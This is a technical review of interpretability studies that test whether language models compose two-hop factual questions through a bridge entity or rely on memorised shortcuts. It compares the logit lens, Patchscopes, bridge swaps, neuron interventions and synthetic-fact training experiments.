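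The logit lens's weakness in early layers also matters because Biran and colleagues usually found e2 there. In LLaMA 2 13B, their hits at "Imagine" fell into two clusters. One came from late layers and appeared almost only when they inserted the state after the last layer of the second run, which amounts to applying the logit lens. The other came from early layers, where the logit lens did not rank the entity among its top tokens, although the model could describe it in words when it had more layers to process the state.

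To address this problem, Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with another version of Patchscopes, which inserts the state into a prompt of repeated tokens and reads off the token that the model would repeat next. The overall results were similar, but the r² with task geometry fell from 0.65 to 0.30. They suggest that e2 may be easier to read in the form that the logit lens uses. Part of the 0.65 could also come from the logit lens itself, because both the item score and the measure of geometry rely on the model's output vectors. The second method also reads one token at a time, so it has the same difficulty with names.

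They also tested whether the score predicts a causal effect. They took a state in which e2 was prominent from a run on one word, for example in the German version of the task, and inserted it into a run on a different word in the Spanish version. For items with high scores, the swap nearly eliminated support for the original answer and moved some towards the Spanish opposite of the first word. The effects were smaller for items with low scores. But they inserted every state at one typical location, which they had identified from high-scoring items. If low-scoring items hold e2 elsewhere, the swap would miss it just as the lens did.

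Biran and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how often decoding fails. A model's answer is produced from its last token, so when the answer is right, that token must carry enough information to produce e3. Patchscopes still failed to recover e3 there for 14% to 29% of right answers, which the researchers attribute to approximations in decoding. Its failure rate for e2 is probably higher, because the model never has to output e2 and so need not keep it in a form close to words. If decoding fails to detect 20% to 30% of the bridges that the model did recall, a good part of the 25% to 54% of misses could be failures of the method.

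### Larger models and questions that resist shortcuts

These studies used fairly small models, which could conceivably have answered any of the questions from a memorised link. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) decoded hidden steps in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. Some of its questions are two-hop questions whose answer is a letter, such as the last letter in the name of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The bridge is Chandigarh and the answer is "h". There is no reason for text about Haryana to link the state to that letter, so apart from lucky guesses, a right answer very probably involved the city.

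Brauer and colleagues placed filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer, which raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. They then applied the logit lens to every filler token in the upper half of the layers. They subtracted the average result across all questions, to remove tokens that always score highly, summed the remaining scores and kept the 50 highest tokens for each question. They gave this list, without the question, to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked it what the first model had been thinking about. They counted a hit if the right city or element was among its first two guesses. As a control, they also asked for guesses from the list of a different question.

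| Model and bridge entity | Right answers | Wrong answers | List from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, chemical element | 96% | 96% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, capital city | 86% | 81% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2, chemical element | 96% | 98% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2, capital city | 79% | 67% | 0.4% |

These results are with ten dots. The control shows how often the procedure produces the right entity without any information about the question. This happens around 1% of the time, so chance explains almost none of the hits. The main results of Biran and colleagues include no such baseline.

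On questions like these, a miss is probably a failure of the method or a lucky guess by the model. Among correct answers, the miss rate ranged from 4% for elements to 21% for Kimi K2's capitals. Without the judge model, a check for part of the name among the top two words on the list missed 23% to 32% for elements and about 42% for capitals. So this simpler check can miss e2 on two questions in five even when the model very probably recalled it.

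The judge may infer e2 from related words in the list. If the list contains "Haryana", the judge can use general knowledge of Indian geography to supply Chandigarh, even if the hidden states did not encode the city. Brauer and colleagues tested this on a different task, adding the atomic numbers of two elements. They replaced the two true numbers on each list with random ones and left the element names in place. The judge still recovered both numbers for 39% of DeepSeek V3's questions and 28% of Kimi K2's, compared with 82% and 90% from the full lists. They conclude that the judge mostly picks from what the list contains. The size of the drop supports this, but 39% and 28% are too large to ignore.

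Their arithmetic questions show how uneven the readings can be within a single question. One defines a variable as 50 and a second as twice the first minus 21, then asks for twice the second minus 29, so the steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. The names and numbers are random, so the model can't have memorised the answer. On the questions of this kind that DeepSeek V3 got right, the middle value (79 here) was among the top two numbers 82% of the time. The value just before it (100 here) was among the top two only 11% of the time, and among the top ten 64% of the time. If the test for working through the steps were whether the earlier value was in the top two, most of these answers would look like shortcuts.

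The addition task also shows how scores based on rank can mislead. Both numbers to be added were among DeepSeek V3's top two on 34% of its right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. On right answers, the sum often took one of the two places. Similarly, e3 can push e2 down the ranking precisely when the model has used e2, although Khandelwal and Pavlick reduce this problem by taking the best rank from any layer.

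Filler makes intermediate results easier to read than on ordinary prompts, because the model has extra tokens in which to hold them. Without filler, DeepSeek V3's two numbers were only weakly readable at the token where it answers. Brauer and colleagues also chose tasks whose hidden step is a single number, city or element, and they note that their method can't detect information that isn't expressed in the directions of the output vocabulary. High rates on these questions therefore don't guarantee high rates on prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

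### Hits by accident

Decoding can also produce a name that the hidden state didn't contain. *Layer-Order Inversion*, which uses the same Patchscopes procedure as Biran and colleagues, warns that states from the earliest layers can lead the model to generate almost random text. Such text often mentions countries and cities, which are also common bridge entities.

Sampling thousands of continuations per question makes a lucky hit more likely. If each of 4,800 continuations independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the right country by luck, at least one would do so on 38% of questions. Real continuations resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, and nobody has measured the chance for a single continuation. Still, the calculation shows why a rate like 49% is hard to interpret without a control. A hit on an obscure songwriter is stronger evidence than a hit on France, because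 the songwriter is very unlikely to come up by accident.

*Layer-Order Inversion* tries to remove the accidental hits by discarding the generated texts least similar to the question. The results barely changed until the filter removed 90% of the texts. The entities then tended to appear in somewhat later layers, as one would expect if some of the earliest hits had been noise. However, similarity to the question doesn't show that a hit is real, and a filter this strict may also discard real hits.

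These are errors about what the state contains. Even when the state does contain e2, the model may not use it to produce the answer, as also happens in some models trained on invented facts. Better decoding would not reveal this, because e2 has already been decoded correctly.

### The order in which e2 and e3 appear

The order in which e2 and e3 become readable might help label a case where the mere presence of e2 doesn't. If a model composes, it should identify e2 first and then use it to find e3. A token's state after a given layer can draw on earlier tokens only through their states in previous layers. So if e3 is already readable at "is" in layer 5 and the model doesn't identify Lennon at "Imagine" until layer 8, it can't have used Lennon to find e3 that early.

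Averages support the rule. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues first found e2 at "Imagine" around layer 8 and e3 at "is" around layer 17. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trains a model for two-hop questions and applies the logit lens to it. By layer 5, e2 already had a high probability, and the paper describes this layer as the transition between the two hops.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (its entity numbering starts at 0, so its e1 is e2 here) examined two- to four-hop questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark built for testing edits to a model's facts. In Llama 3 8B, the two-hop averages follow the expected order, with the bridge readable from layer 4.6 and the answer from layer 10.1. On four-hop questions the average order reverses, and the final answer is readable at the last token from layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. The strict filter shrinks this gap from 1.4 layers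 to between 0.2 and 0.8, so noise seems to explain part of the reversal.

For labeling individual questions, per-question counts matter more than averages. Patchscopes found both the bridge entity (e2) and the answer (e3) on 258 two-hop questions for Llama 3 8B. The answer became readable in a strictly earlier layer than the bridge entity on 37.2% of them, in the same layer on 5.4%, and in a later layer, as expected, on 57.4%. If the order were random whenever the layers differed, each order would occur about 47% of the time. The tendency is real but too weak to label a single question. On four-hop questions, the share with the answer strictly earlier was 69.8%.

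If e3 becomes readable before e2, the model hasn't necessarily used a shortcut. Failing to detect e2 in the early layers could make it look late, and detecting e3 by accident could make it look early. Some of these items may well be real shortcuts, because the questions had to pass only the knowledge check. Both routes could also operate on the same question, with a memorised link making e3 readable early and composition adding to its support later.

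*Layer-Order Inversion* puts this last possibility in the form of an equation. For two hops, leaving out any further pathways, it becomes:

P(e3) ≈ P(hop route) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · P(e3 | e2, r2) + P(direct route) · P(e3 | direct route)

Suppose that the hop route has a weight of 0.6 and each of its two steps succeeds with probability 0.9, while the direct route has a weight of 0.4 and gives the right answer half of the time. The hop route then contributes 0.49 to the probability of the answer and the direct route 0.20. Composition accounts for about 71% of the support, so 0.71 would be a good label for the question. Decoding can show that e2 and e3 are present, and in which layers, but not how much weight each route has.

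To test how much individual hidden states contribute to the answer, *Layer-Order Inversion* replaced them with versions from a run in which random noise had corrupted the question's subject, then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, which fits an early guess at the answer influencing the output. In Llama 3 8B, the model behind the 37.2% figure, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. In that model, an early e3 may often be present without contributing much to the answer, so even a correctly measured inversion would be weak evidence of a shortcut.

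## Changing the bridge entity inside the model and watching the answer

Decoding can show that a hidden state contains the bridge entity, e2, but not whether the model uses it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They could decode e2, the state or country, at both the city's name and the last token before the answer. Replacing e2 at the city's name changed the answer to match on 92–98% of questions, but their interventions showed that the model did not use e2 at the last token.

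### The bridge-swap test

A bridge swap replaces e2 inside the model with another entity of the same kind, e2′, and checks whether the answer changes from r2(e2) to r2(e2′). For the Dallas question, the swap replaces Texas with California, and a model that composes the facts should answer Sacramento. Zahedi and colleagues made this swap at "Dallas" after layer 21 of 34. The model gave Austin a probability of 92% before the swap and Sacramento 89% after it.

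The test works only if the model can correctly output r2(e2′), which can be checked with a prompt like "The capital of California is". The original and replacement answers must also differ. If the question asks which ocean borders a country, replacing Portugal with Spain is uninformative because the answer is the Atlantic for both.

The hardest requirement is that the edit should change e2 and nothing else. Copying the whole hidden state from a prompt about Oakland doesn't meet it. That state contains California, but it also contains Oakland, so a model with a memorised link from Oakland to Sacramento would pass the test without composing anything. Zahedi and colleagues therefore used a narrower edit:

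h′ = h − (h·d_old) d_old + s·|h·d_old| d_new

Here h is the hidden state, and d_old and d_new are unit vectors in the directions for "Texas" and "California". The edit removes the state's component along the Texas direction and adds s times as much of the California direction. The rest of the state stays the same.

The directions come from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in a hidden state shifts the model's output at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The average gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. In its basic form, the J-lens covers only concepts whose names are single tokens, so it can handle "Texas" but probably not "John Lennon".

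Another control is to replace e2 with itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* takes the representation of e2 from a prompt about a different fact and inserts it into the two-hop question, which should leave the answer unchanged. If inserting the representation of Texas from a prompt about Houston stops a model from answering Austin, the edit has disturbed something other than the identity of the state.

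The swap has four possible results, and only the first has a fairly clear meaning:

| Answer after replacing Texas with California | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sacramento | The model can apply the second fact to the state in its hidden states |
| Austin | The model used another route, or the edit was too weak, too late or in the wrong place |
| Some other city | The edited state mattered, but the edit didn't cleanly replace Texas |
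| California | The bridge entity influences the output as a rival answer |

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports two of these results in models that process both images and text. One question showed the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Editing the components that represent the country changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", the correct answer for Greece. In a question about an airport code, an edit that replaced Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer from CPH (Copenhagen) to SIN (Singapore) instead of KIN (Kingston). The second edit evidently affected how the model processed the country, but a yes-or-no test would have to count the result as either a pass or a failure.

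Even if the answer changes to match the new bridge entity, the edit may have created the composition that it seems to detect. Zahedi and colleagues used a strength of 4 in the Dallas example, so they added four times as much California as they had removed Texas. The result shows that the model can get from a US state represented in its hidden states to that state's capital, but not that Texas, at its original strength, determined the answer. A memorised link may have supplied Austin until the much stronger California signal overrode it. The same change in the answer at strength 1 would be better evidence.

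### TwoHopFact: a nudge instead of a swap

Yang and colleagues' 2024 study, which found the average of about 40% against 25% by chance, used a gentler intervention. Its dataset, TwoHopFact, was built from well-known entities in Wikidata and pairs each two-hop prompt with a one-hop prompt that has the same answer. The study tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To test the first hop, Yang and colleagues defined an entity recall score, a version of the logit lens:

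recall(e2) = log softmax(W·norm(h)), read off at the first token of e2's name

The hidden state h comes from the last token of the phrase that describes e2, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". W is the output layer's matrix, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before that layer. The researchers compared Stevie Wonder's score in this prompt with his score after changing the song to "Thriller", or the relation to "a plagiarist of". They counted a success when the original phrase gave the higher score.

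For the second hop, they nudged h in the direction that increases the recall score fastest. A consistency score then measured how similar the model's output was to its output for the one-hop prompt:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂), where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p₂ and p₁ are the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, respectively. The score rises as the two distributions become more alike. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it also works when the model is wrong about the singer's mother.

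The table shows the success rate in the best layer. Chance would give 0.50 on each test, which the researchers confirmed for the second hop using a model with random weights.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation changed | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts when the researchers changed the song and on 38% when they changed the relation.

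The abstract reports that the model used the pathway in more than 80% of prompts for certain relation types. These are the 12 types (23% of the total) in which both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts. The researchers chose 64% because two independent tests that each succeed on 80% of prompts would both succeed on 0.8² = 64% of them. The two tests may therefore have succeeded together on only about two thirds of the prompts in some of these types.

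### What one success says about one prompt

By the earlier estimate, a prompt that passed both tests had only a 50% chance of being a composed one. The same reasoning applies to the first-hop test alone. Let p be the share of prompts on which the model really recalls e2. Suppose that recall always produces a success and that every other prompt is a coin toss. For the 7B model:

0.71 = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 0.42

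Recall accounts for 42 percentage points of the 71% success rate, and luck for the other 29. A single success therefore reflects recall about 59% of the time (0.42 ÷ 0.71). When the relation is changed, the success rate is 63%, with 26 points from recall (p = 0.26), so a success reflects recall about 41% of the time (0.26 ÷ 0.63).

The estimate is sensitive to the coin-toss assumption. If prompts without recall succeed 55% of the time instead of 50%, p falls to 0.36 and only half of the successes reflect recall. Accounting for prompts where the model recalls e2 but the score doesn't detect it would raise p.

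Yang and colleagues drew one replacement song at random for each prompt, but drawing 20 would help. If the model doesn't recall Stevie Wonder, his score for "Superstition" should be equally likely to take any place among the 21 songs, so it would come first only about 5% of the time. If real recall always put it first, 94% of the prompts that passed would reflect recall. The comparison prompts would take 20 times as many runs, which is little compute by the standards of this research.

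The second-hop test can't replace a bridge swap, no matter how often it is repeated, because it shows only whether a tiny increase in recall moves the output in the right direction. That effect could be far too small to change the model's answer.

### The Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) swapped the bridge entity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They used the same Dallas question that Zahedi and colleagues later used.

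The researchers first built a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the replacement uses 30 million features, units that more often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the answer. They pruned the weak connections and grouped related features by hand.

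In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted the answer Austin together with features for "capital". The researchers tested this in Claude itself by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model gave other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to give words that weren't capitals.

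The researchers took the California features from the same question about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California ones. The model answered Sacramento. Similar swaps worked with other places, but they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state. They suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the mechanism. A swap tested at only one strength might therefore have worked for a state but failed for a country, even though the model was answering the same question about Dallas both times.

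The graph also contained direct positive connections from the Dallas features to Austin, so two-step reasoning and a shortcut both supported the same answer on the same prompt. The successful swap shows that the two-step route could determine the output once the researchers had altered it. It doesn't establish how much of the original support for Austin came through Texas, and the shortcut alone could have been enough.

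Lindsey and colleagues report finding several parallel routes like these in almost every prompt they investigated. But they don't claim that their method can label prompts in general. It gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from those successes. The replacement model reconstructs the original imperfectly and takes its attention patterns as given, so they treat the graphs as hypotheses and count changes in the original model's output as the most important check.

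Labour is another obstacle. The researchers say the overall picture usually becomes clear within one to two hours per graph, and validation can take longer. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and leave perhaps 750 questions unexplained. Work on individual neurons may reduce the labour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 state-capital questions like the Dallas one, without first building a replacement model.

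### How often a swap misses a bridge that the model uses

To interpret an unchanged answer, we need cases where the model certainly uses the entity, such as one-hop questions, which name it in the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma prompts such as "Q: France" after five worked examples of countries and their capitals, then swapped France for Japan at the France token with a strength of 2. The model must use the country's name to answer, so an ideal swap would always produce Tokyo.

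| Task | Swap gives the new answer | Copying the whole state gives it | Random edit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% | 0% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% | 1% |
| Word to its opposite | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| English to French | 1% | 88% | 0% |

The swap failed on 27% of the capital questions and nearly all of the questions about ordinary words. When it failed on the factual questions, the model kept its original answer, as it would if it had taken a shortcut. The researchers attribute the failures on ordinary words to the J-lens, which averages over many contexts and loses words with many meanings. Country names mean much the same thing in every context. Whether the test works on a question may therefore depend on the type of its bridge entity.

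These rates can't be assumed to hold for two-hop questions, where Zahedi and colleagues got 92–98%, but they show how missed cases lead to wrong labels for individual questions. Suppose a model composes on 60 of 100 questions, and the swap changes the answer on 73% of those and on none of the others. About 16 composed questions and 40 shortcut questions would then keep their original answers. Labelling all 56 as shortcuts would mislabel 29% of them.

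The choice of direction also matters. When Zahedi and colleagues did the swap with the logit lens's directions, it succeeded on only 2% of the capital questions and 16% of the company questions in the layers where the J-lens swap worked best. Someone who had tried only this version might have concluded that the model doesn't use the country name in its prompt.

An edit can also miss a bridge entity if it is made at the wrong layer. Editing the country had no effect after layer 21 or 22, because the model had already copied the needed information to later tokens. For a two-hop question, an edit must come after the model has recalled e2 and before it has passed e2 on. This interval may be short or absent for some items. For instance, the J-lens first ranked "comfortable" in its top five at layer 23, too late to swap it. Testing at one fixed layer would miss such items, but testing at every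 layer would give each item many more chances to pass by accident.

### Neurons that move the answer to the bridge

The most thorough recent study of how such interventions behave on individual questions is *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). It uses 20 two-hop questions. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the bridge is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They answered nearly all of the single-fact questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions, and Yavuz kept 10 or 11 of these per model for the main analysis.

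For each question, he selected 12 neurons at the last token and set them to their values from the one-hop question about the film's main character. He then checked whether the model preferred Simba to Scar. He also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, which showed how many were needed for the change.

| Model | Answer changed to the bridge | Two separate subsets could each do it | Effect on the same question | Effect on other questions |
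|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

The effect is the drop in the answer's lead over the bridge entity, divided by the original lead, so when it exceeds 1 the bridge has overtaken the answer. Intervening on twelve random neurons never changed an answer. The selected neurons behaved much the same when Yavuz reworded the question, and the subsets that worked best on one wording also worked best on others (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). The selected neurons had little effect on other questions. A label for one question might therefore apply to its paraphrases, but each new question would need its own search.

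The experiment is weaker evidence on whether the model composed the answer. It inserts values from a run whose answer was "Simba" at the token where the model is about to answer. This would probably push a model towards "Simba" however it reached "Scar", even through a memorised link between the film and its villain. Values from an unrelated two-hop question also cut the answer's lead by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect is general disruption. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

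An earlier part of the study shows why random neurons aren't a sufficient control. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal reduced the model's lead for the right capital by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But setting the 12 neurons to the values they took on questions about other capitals barely changed the lead. They supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed on every question, and that signal showed no sign of being specific to Paris. Labeling a single question by the effect of removing these neurons would therefore have given the same label for any question about capitals.

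A test that removes one component is harder to interpret when two groups of neurons with no members in common can each change the answer. Yavuz found such groups in 13 of 15 cases where the model's original lead was small, but in only 4 of 13 where it was large. He chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. Still, it suggests that many different edits can more easily change a less confident model's answer, so passing the test on such a question is weaker evidence about any one component.

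### The bridge as a rival answer

When Yavuz's models got a question wrong, they often gave the bridge, for example Denmark instead of Copenhagen for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) examined the same kind of error in LLaMA 2 7B with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". On 568 questions about people, the model gave the right answer (here Leopold) 52.3% of the time and the bridge (Maria) 42.4% of the time. On the remaining 5.3%, it answered as if the prompt had left out the mother, which here would give Mozart's own wife, Constanze.

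Logit flow is a method for identifying which layers and tokens contribute to a model's final prediction. For each neuron in the later layers, it measures how much adding the neuron's output to the hidden state increases the log probability of that prediction. It then looks for earlier neurons that strongly activate the later neurons with the largest effect.

Yu and colleagues found that the token "mother", where the model works out Maria, contributed much more on questions where the model wrongly answered with the bridge. Their explanation is that the model retrieves Maria from "mother" at around layer 28, which leaves only layers 28 to 31 to find her husband, so the late retrieval raises the probability of Leopold a little and that of Maria a lot.

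Yu and colleagues added a small trainable component that let earlier layers use what later ones had found. Accuracy on the two-hop dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B. This agrees in part with the timing explanation that Biran and colleagues tested by back-patching, but the gain may partly reflect what the component learned from its training questions.

e2 can strongly affect the output without leading to e3, so a test that counts any large effect as use would label many of these failed questions as composed. Removing Maria from the hidden states might even increase the probability of Leopold, because Maria is the main competing answer. A useful test has to measure how much e2 supports r2(e2) specifically, which is why the bridge swap checks for Sacramento and not just for any change.

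### From a verdict to a share

Two tests of the same question can disagree when a shortcut and a composed route both support Austin, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing the model's representation of Texas may leave the answer unchanged, while replacing it with California may change the answer to Sacramento because the inserted representation overrides the shortcut. The first test would classify the answer as a shortcut and the second as composed, even though the model's original computation is the same in both.

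Backup components add to the difficulty. Yavuz cites earlier work that found attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones (the Hydra effect). So a model may normally depend on e2 and still recover when researchers remove it. There may also be more than one bridge entity to remove, since Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) found that middle layers represent a set of possible intermediate answers. If the state for "Dallas" partly represents Oklahoma as well as Texas, a swap that removes only Texas leaves part of the composed route in place.

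It is therefore better to report how much of the answer's probability depends on e2 than to give a yes or no. *Layer-Order Inversion* already measures the drop in the right answer's probability after a state has been corrupted. Dividing such a drop by the original probability gives a share:

share = 1 − P(e3 with e2 removed) ÷ P(e3 in the original run)

In the earlier example from that paper's equation, removing e2 would reduce the answer's probability from 0.69 to 0.20, the same 71% relative drop as before.

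That example adds the two routes' probabilities. In a model, however, components add to scores, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities at the end. Suppose the composed route and the shortcut each add 2 to Austin's score, and all other answers together have a score of 0. Austin's probability is then e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + 1), or 98%. The table shows Austin's probability after each of three edits.

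| Edit | Probability of Austin | Share by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Texas | 88% | 10% |
| Replace it with California, which adds 2 to Sacramento | 47% | 52% |
| Replace it with California, which adds 4 to Sacramento | 12% | 88% |

The two routes contribute equally, yet the calculated share ranges from 10% to 88%, because a swap both removes support for Austin and introduces a competitor. The formula should therefore use removal instead of a swap. Even then, it measures how much of the probability would disappear without e2, which is small whenever the shortcut is sufficient to produce the answer. Researchers can compare the routes' contributions by using the log odds, log(P ÷ (1 − P)), in place of the probability. Removing Texas reduces Austin's log odds from 4 to 2, which gives the correct share of one half.

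Researchers could check the result with a reverse swap, inserting Texas into the question about Oakland and measuring the rise in Austin's probability. Oakland has no memorised link to Austin, so any rise would have to come from the insertion. If inserting Texas at the strength it had in the Dallas question doesn't raise Austin's probability, the composed route probably contributed little to the original answer. If it raises the probability a lot, while removing Texas from the Dallas question lowers it only slightly, the model most likely had two sufficient routes. A share near 10% would then be an accurate measure of dependence, but the label "shortcut" would be wrong.

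## Models trained on invented facts, where the route to the answer is known

For the question about Dallas, nobody knows how much the model's answer depended on the intermediate step of Texas, so when two tests disagree there is no correct label to check them against. Training a model on invented facts comes closer to providing that label. Researchers make up entities and relations, train a model on them and keep some two-hop combinations out of the training data. A model that answers a withheld question correctly can't be repeating a memorised answer.

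### Practised and isolated facts

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a small eight-layer model with the GPT-2 design from scratch on 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Every entity and relation was a single meaningless token, so the model started with no knowledge of them. Each entity had 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. The researchers used 38,000 of these "practised" facts both on their own and as hops in 273,600 two-hop training questions. The other 2,000 "isolated" facts appeared only on their own.

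Training went through three phases. In phase I, the model memorised the single facts and the two-hop training questions but could answer almost no new questions. In phase II, it learned to answer withheld combinations of two practised facts. Much later, in phase III, it could also answer questions that combined an isolated first fact with a practised second one. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model on certain facts alone and as first hops, but never as second hops. The model consistently failed withheld questions that needed those facts as second hops.

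In phase I, the model answers two-hop training questions correctly because it has memorised the answers. From phase II on, the same model also answers withheld questions correctly, so it must be using a general rule, most plausibly composition.

Ye and colleagues checked this with a version of the bridge swap. Their questions had the order e1, r1, r2, so the model could identify the bridge entity, e2, at r1. They copied the hidden state at r1 from one question into another and counted a success if the model applied the second question's r2 to the first question's bridge entity. The swap almost never worked in phase I. Once the model could answer withheld questions, the swap worked mainly in the middle layers.

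### Bridges that are readable but unused

The researchers then tried to decode e2 from the hidden state at r1 after layer 5, one of the places where the swap worked. They either applied the logit lens to the state directly or inserted it into another randomly chosen question and read the output after the remaining layers had processed it. The table shows how often they recovered e2.

| First fact and method | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
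|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, logit lens | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Practised, remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Isolated, logit lens | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Isolated, remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

For practised facts, the logit lens found e2 almost as often in phase I, when the model answered from memory (92% of answers), as in phase II, when it composed (about 99%). Labelling an answer as composed whenever the logit lens found e2 would therefore mislabel most memorised answers. In an equal mix of the two, only 52% of the answers labelled composed would be correctly labelled.

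Ye and colleagues also compared the two kinds of fact in phase II, when the model could use only practised facts as first hops. They report no significant difference in how well e2 could be decoded. This holds when the remaining layers process the state (99.9% and 98.6%), but the logit lens gave 98.8% and 81.3%. The phase I result is cleaner evidence because the phase II logit lens results did give some information about which bridges the model could use.

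The entity e2 is readable this early because the state at r1 can't depend on the later token r2, so it is the same whether the input is the single fact (e1, r1) or the two-hop question (e1, r1, r2). Training on the single fact teaches the model to output e2 at r1. Finding e2 there therefore shows that the model knows the first fact, which a knowledge check would already have shown. Any reading taken at r1 must also be the same for two questions that share e1 and r1, even if the model composes facts for one and has memorised the answer to the other.

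Some English phrasings put the second relation before the entity, so the model's state at the entity could depend on that relation. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the state at "Imagine" could be different if the question asked for the performer's birthplace instead. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the state at "mother" can't depend on "spouse", which comes later.

Composition can also be mistaken for a shortcut. In another version of the experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the two-hop training questions but removed the single facts they were built from. Early in training, the model could state some of the missing facts, so it seemed to hold e2 in a form its output layer could read. That ability soon declined, while its accuracy on withheld two-hop questions kept rising. The model had apparently moved to a representation of e2 that worked for the second hop but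 didn't translate into a word. Someone using a logit lens would probably have classified these answers as shortcuts, although a trained linear probe might still have found e2.

### Where probes and interventions agree

Decoding is more convincing when an intervention at the same place in the model confirms it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on 500 invented people linked by 20 relations. The questions had up to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model saw every individual fact in training, and with enough training questions it answered withheld questions almost perfectly. It needed 20,000 training questions for two hops, ten times as many for three and a hundred times as many for four.

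The researchers trained linear probes on the four-hop model's hidden states to identify each person in the chain. Each place in the chain had 100 possible people, so chance accuracy was 1%. Only the last token, just before the answer, consistently held information about all four people. The probes did poorly at the other tokens after the name in the question.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by replacing the last token's state with the state from another question that differed in only one person in the chain. If the first person differs, replacing the state in a layer just before the model looks up the second person should lead it to the wrong second person and lower the probability of the right answer. Once the model has identified the second person, the replacement should have little effect, because that person is the same in both questions.

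The results fit step-by-step lookup. Replacing the first person had its strongest effect in the first layer and little effect later. The second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the third and fourth mattered in deeper layers. Replacing states at the other tokens after the name had no significant effect, which agrees with the probes. Depth tests on a smaller dataset also support step-by-step lookup. A three-layer model scored 96% on two hops, 55% on three and 38% on four.

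The researchers also prove that depth must grow with the number of hops for some sets of relations, if the model's attention pattern doesn't depend on the head entity:

L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the size of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. For the paper's model at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound for four hops is far below one layer, and the evidence against a shallow shortcut has to come from the experiments.

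This is good evidence about the model as a whole, but only a partial validation. Nearly all the answers seem to have come from the same lookup, so the study couldn't test whether the probes give false alarms on known shortcuts. It also measured whether the intervention lowered the probability of the right answer, not whether it produced a specific new one, and the results are averages over 3,000 questions.

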